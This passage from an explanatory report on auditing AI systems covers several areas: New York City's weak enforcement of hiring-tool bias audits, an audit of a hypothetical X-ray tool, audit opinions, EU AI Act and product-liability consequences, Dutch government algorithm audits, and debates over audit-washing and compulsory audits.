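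The department had found one case of non-compliance in these companies' published bias audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the complaint process was tested, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

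The 17 cases were only potential violations, and they don't show how common violations are. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the sample left out any employer that ignored the law completely.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. This is a serious weakness because applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them, let alone whether the law covers it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their figures are consistent with DLA Piper's.

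### Changes to hiring rules in 2026

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. These changes are evidence of greater capacity, but not yet of penalties under Local Law 144. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

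Other states have not copied the audit requirement. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to notify employees when they use AI, but it has postponed its detailed rules. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027. It does not require bias audits, but its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test thoroughly, whereas New York's law can leave an employer worse off for publishing an honest result.

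The federal four-fifths benchmark is in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses to judge whether a hiring practice has a discriminatory effect. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face claims over discriminatory effects. The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, according to Ogletree Deakins. Auditors in New York City still have to calculate impact ratios because the city's own rules require them. But if federal officials stop using the benchmark,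 employers will have less reason to worry about a ratio below four-fifths, such as 0.67.

### Comparing the three fields

| | Medical devices | Bank models | Hiring tools in New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The maker | Bank staff or contractors with enough independence from the developers | An outside auditor, usually paid by the employer |
| What they check | Safety and performance for the intended use | Design, data, and predictions against outcomes | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
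| Timing | Before sale, and before each update | Usually before first use, then as the model's importance requires | Within the year before use |
| Who reviews the result | The FDA, before sale and in inspections | Internal auditors and bank supervisors | The city, mostly after complaints |
| Public disclosure | A summary of each authorised device, and notices of recalls | Almost none | A summary on the employer's website |
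| Sanction | No permission to sell, recalls or court action | Action against unsafe practices or violations of law | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day |

The evidence for comparing these systems is uneven. Researchers have studied Local Law 144 closely and have mostly documented its failures. Some evidence suggests that clinically validated medical devices are recalled less often, but the link is uncertain. Banks' validation reports and supervisors' findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well effective challenge works.

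The clearest lesson is that a regulated organisation should not have the final say on whether the law applies to it. A hospital can look up whether the FDA has authorised an X-ray tool, but a job applicant who finds no bias audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the law required one. The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to register it and explain why any unaudited tool is exempt.

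The evidence also favours having an authority review the whole file before a system is used. In New York City, even the department's later checks of published audits missed most of the potential problems. Advance review would take time and money, and a city agency could hardly examine every employer's software, but it could review each vendor's product once and then check a sample of employers for differences in how they use it.

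Independence matters less if the auditor's task is too narrow. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the vendor, a stricter rule than bank validators face. But the auditor only has to calculate ratios and has no power to get a tool changed. A bank validator is less independent of the developers, but is expected to question the model's purpose, design and data, and to have enough influence to get it changed. A hiring audit with that scope would also check whether the tool is a valid way to select people for the job.

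Publication has been more useful to researchers than to applicants. Trained students struggled to find the reports, and none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. But the Comptroller's staff could check the department's work only because the department had reviewed companies that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had identified from published audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public register in a standard, machine-readable format, and that older versions stay available. The city could also use the register to see which employers had missed a year's audit, without waiting for a complaint.

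## How audit findings lead to accountability

In the audit of version 2.0, the X-ray tool did not pass the detection test, although its phone alerts all arrived. The auditor also found that the company had released the alerts with no test of them on file. An auditor can't fine the company or switch the tool off, so the findings have to reach someone who can, in words that person can rely on.

### Grading a finding and getting it fixed

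Auditors usually grade their findings so that readers can tell which are urgent. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, defines two grades. A nonconformity is *major* if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and *minor* otherwise. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can amount to a major one if they point to a systemic failure.

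The missing alert test could be a minor or a major nonconformity. It is probably minor if the company tested every other new function and forgot this one. If the auditor checks the last five releases and finds untested functions in three of them, the release process isn't working, and the nonconformity is major. Both grades describe the company's management, not the danger to patients. Even a minor nonconformity can involve the function that calls a doctor to the bedside, so the auditor should rate the risk to patients separately.

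The company then has to make a *correction*, which removes the fault, and take *corrective action*, which removes its cause. Here the correction is to test the alerts, and the corrective action might be a rule against releasing a version while any requirement lacks a test result. Before granting a certificate, a certifier has to verify that the company has dealt with each major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for fixing a minor one.

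The detection rate is harder to fix. The company could retrain the model, run a larger test to check whether the tool is already good enough, or limit the tool's intended use to fixed scanners. The last option is the cheapest and would quickly correct the documents, but it would leave the hospital without a tool for many of its sickest patients. A follow-up report should therefore state how the company closed a finding.

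### What the opinion can state

Accountants who report on matters other than past financial statements often follow an international standard called ISAE 3000, which has two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the company complied with the criteria in all material respects. A matter is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's readers. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to their attention suggesting that the company had not complied.

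Readers of a limited assurance report need to know what the auditor did, because the negative wording can be true but uninformative. An auditor who sampled only five of the X-ray company's software changes could easily miss every unreviewed one and then truthfully write that no missing reviews had come to their attention.

The term "limited assurance" can also be a grade. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, uses four audit ratings, which Birhane and colleagues list as high, reasonable, limited and very limited assurance. A "limited" rating there is a poor mark for the organisation, whereas in an accountant's report the term describes the depth of the auditor's work and doesn't imply that the organisation did badly.

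For the X-ray tool, the right opinion depends on the exact criterion. If the company has to *demonstrate* a detection rate of 85%, with the lower end of the 95% interval at or above that figure, the auditor can state firmly that it has not done so. If the criterion is only that the true rate must be at least 85%, the test is inconclusive. In both cases the auditor could give a *qualified* opinion, which approves everything "except for" a named problem. If the problem is too large to treat as an exception, a failure to meet the criteria leads to an *adverse* opinion and a lack of evidence leads to a *disclaimer*. A hospital that X-rays most emergency patients with portable scanners could reasonably consider the problem that large.

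| Evidence | Wording it justifies | Wording that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| 176 of 200 collapsed lungs flagged | "On new portable-scanner images, version 2.0 flagged 88% (95% interval: 83% to 92%). This does not demonstrate a rate of 85%." | "Version 2.0 exceeds the required 85%." |
| 300 of 300 alerts delivered | "All 300 test alerts arrived. The data are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%." | "Alerts always reach the doctor on duty." |
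| No trial with patients | "We did not assess whether the tool shortens the wait for treatment." | "The tool gets patients treated sooner." |
| The audit as a whole | "Our opinion covers version 2.0 at an alert cutoff of 0.5." | "Independently audited and safe." |

The auditor would also be wrong to report that the tool detects fewer than 85% of collapsed lungs, because the interval includes rates well above 85%.

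### Who can act on the report

| Reader | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or employer | Stop using the system, or demand repairs or money back | Its contract, and its dependence on the system |
| Notified body | Refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate | Many systems don't need a certificate |
| Public authority | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and fine the company | It has to learn of the problem |
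| Court | Award compensation or forbid a practice | Somebody has to sue |
| Parliament, press and public | Ask questions and apply pressure | They can't compel the company to act |

Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, even a private audit can have legal effects. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. An adverse audit report could well give the provider that reason, so ignoring the report would be legally risky. A notified body that finds a certified system non-compliant must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal.

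The European Union's *Article 99* (2024) sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach their main duties. Notified bodies face the same maximum if they breach certain duties. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a company that gives notified bodies or authorities incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This fine doesn't apply to false information given to a private auditor. If the X-ray company showed a false test record to an auditor hired by the hospital, the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on the law of fraud.

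For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the *lower* of the two amounts. If the X-ray company had a turnover of €3 million, it could be fined at most €90,000 for breaching its duties as a provider. Losing its certificate is the greater threat, because that would end its sales. The maker of hiring software has no certificate, so an authority would have to order it to withdraw the product.

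Audit records also help people affected by a system, though mostly indirectly. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority. The applicant has no right to the audit file, but the authority can demand the technical documentation, which providers must keep for ten years. Providers need to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months unless other law requires longer, so an applicant who learns after a year that software rejected her may find that the logs of her case no longer exist.

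### Suing over a defective product

A person injured by a product can claim compensation from its manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

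Suppose the X-ray tool reaches the market in 2027 and sends an alert to a doctor who is off duty. A patient with a collapsed lung waits three hours and suffers a lasting injury. She can't inspect the software. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the X-ray and the hospital's phone log, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the material in an understandable form. The judge could then see the company's table of requirements and tests, which has "none on file" beside the phone alerts.

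The court must presume that the tool was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The patient shows that the tool breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and a good test record may be its best way to do so.

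An audit can also remove one of the company's defences. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The company could hardly argue this if an auditor had already found the fault with an ordinary test. If a defect in the tool contributed to the patient's injury, the company would owe her no less because the hospital's out-of-date staff rota also contributed.

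The risk of disclosure gives companies a reason to test less or to keep audits secret. Birhane and colleagues found a law firm that marketed much of its AI work as "privileged and confidential". A court can only order a company to hand over evidence that exists, so the disclosure rule works best alongside laws that require testing and record-keeping.

The directive will do little for rejected job applicants because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job offer. It also does not list auditors among those who can be liable, so the patient could sue the auditor only under other national law.

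### Which audits have had consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of past audits. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and examined selected work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants, companies and governments. They defined effects broadly, including fines, changes to a system, new policies and press coverage. Even with this broad definition, they found that only some audits led to accountability.

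Audits by investigative journalists had the greatest effect. After audits by the newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup, a US Justice Department settlement required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements, and an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients was dropped. Civil society groups often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmically determined cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, though Buolamwini and Gebru's study of gender classifiers led companies to improve their products.

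Audits had more effect when they named a target and made a specific demand, and when the auditors worked with the people affected. The type of auditor and the timing of the audit mattered less. ORCAA's audit of HireVue is one of the weaker cases, because critics considered it too general to support any particular demand. HireVue stopped analysing candidates' faces only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

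This evidence is suggestive, but it does not measure how often audits lead to change. The two newsrooms are among the most prominent in the field, so their record probably overstates how often journalism succeeds, while most commissioned audits are confidential and may have led to repairs that nobody outside the company knows about. Still, in Idaho and in the Facebook case, the finding reached a judge or a government department that could force a change. An auditor of the X-ray tool who names the version, the scanner type and the repair needed could at least make it easier for such an authority to act.

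### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands has an unusually long public record of what followed an audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and policy and reports to parliament, found in 2021 that the government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the court developed a set in consultation with government organisations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains how the court then applied these requirements to nine simple and complex algorithms, chosen partly for their risk and their impact on the public.

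In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit reports that three algorithms met all the requirements, including one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for passports could not itself verify that a supplier's software judged photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which forecast where and when crime was likely.

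The state secretary for digitisation promised action at once, but the Court of Audit found the response of the police and the migration service worrying. That October, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a record of answers to the Dutch House of Representatives, the government reported that the police were working on every point. It also defended them, saying that the Court of Audit had rated 23 of their safeguards for CAS as effective and that most of the others existed but were poorly documented. In further answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the justice minister objected that the Court of Audit had applied general data protection law instead of the separate law on police data. The two sides would have done better to agree before the audit on which law applied.

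The police used CAS for another three and a half years after the 2022 audit. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* records that they phased it out from 1 December 2025 after their own evaluation. When a newspaper article led a member of parliament to ask about this, the minister replied that the system's practical value had been unclear and that its shortcomings were not worth repairing. His answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), don't mention the audit. The audit may have contributed to the decision, but nobody has shown that it did.

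Later audits found similar weaknesses elsewhere. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed risks against opportunities for more than half of the systems, and they did not know whether 35% of those in use met expectations. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The Court of Audit also saw an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, since stricter rules would apply to high-risk ones.

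In 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) returned to the police and checked iTrechter, which searches data from number-plate cameras for suspicious patterns, against 48 risks. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* concludes that the police controlled most of the risks fully or partly. But they had not carried out a legally required privacy assessment, and they didn't track what the system's alerts led to, so nobody could tell how many had been useful.

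The Court of Audit can report the failings it finds but can't order anyone to fix them. The 2022 audit made ministers explain themselves within months, which is part of accountability, but any consequences for the police were slow and hard to trace.

### Whether an audit can take the place of accountability

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that audits can become rituals that reassure people without telling them much about the audited activity. Auditors can rarely examine a complex activity directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing records and procedures that are easy to audit. The result reassures readers, although nobody independent may have examined the activity itself. When a scandal follows, people blame the particular auditor and demand more audits, rather than questioning auditing itself.

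If Power is right, an audit can weaken accountability. A regulator may inspect a certified company less often, and a minister who can point to an audit may face fewer questions.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

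A company can also mislead people without hiding anything from its auditor. The legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system's characteristics, performance or risks. The X-ray company could commission an audit of only its staff training, pass, and advertise the tool as "independently audited".

Publishing audits is a good remedy for audit-washing because readers can see what the criteria omit. It would have done little in the PIP breast implant case, because the auditor did not know about the unapproved silicone.

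Liability gives auditors a reason to be more thorough, but only as thorough as the law requires. In the 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law. The German woman who brought the case lost, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the victims, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

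Enforcement is the most convincing reply. Inspectors with legal powers stopped PIP, and EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. Taking an implant off the production line is a different kind of check from reviewing the procedure for making it, which weakens the objection Power could raise that a failed audit is again being answered with more auditing. The equivalent for software is an unannounced visit to a hospital to compare the installed files with the tested ones. Annex VII of the AI Act does not require unannounced visits, so a notified body for biometric software could audit as TÜV Rheinland did and still follow the rules.

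Power's criticism therefore applies most strongly to audits that examine only procedures and whose results no authority checks. New York City's hiring audits have the second weakness, since the city rarely looked for violations itself.

### The argument over compulsory audits

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, asked the public in 2023 how to hold AI companies accountable. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the resulting report, recommends that the government require audits of designated high-risk systems where regulators have the authority. At a minimum, an audit should be able to check a company's claims about performance and limitations, as well as its governance controls. The NTIA also wanted the government to support independent evaluators, but its recommendations are not binding.

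Commenters disagreed about whether audits should be compulsory, and about whether independent audits were possible before experts had agreed on criteria for everything an audit might cover. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which favours limited government, preferred voluntary codes and industry-led standards. The technology institute of the trade union federation AFL-CIO argued that self-certification had never protected workers well enough, because it usually shows only that a company followed its own or its industry's guidelines. Others feared that audits would become a box-ticking exercise or fall under the industry's control. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, thought audits would be credible only with the right incentives and enough independence and access for auditors.

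The NTIA's answer was to vary the requirement with the level of risk, the sector, the maturity of the testing methods and the resources available. This is sensible, since a regulator could require tests of an X-ray tool's detection rate now and wait for better methods before requiring a verdict on "trustworthiness". But this approach doesn't fully address the worry about weak audits, because a compulsory audit with poor criteria would give audit-washing official backing. The Cordell Institute, a research centre on medicine and law, warned the NTIA that audits and certificates would not create accountability without strong, enforceable rights behind them.

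Farley and Lansang (2025) go further than the NTIA in *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They propose compulsory audits by a profession that follows set standards under government oversight, as in financial auditing, and expect public trust in audited products to encourage innovation. In their main example, an auditor finds that an insurer charges some neighbourhoods too much because its data are out of date. The auditor then plans the remedy and adds new controls to the insurer's systems, and later audits monitor compliance. If the same auditor carried out those later audits, it would be judging its own repairs. A law that makes audits compulsory should leave repairs to the audited company and empower the regulator to require them.
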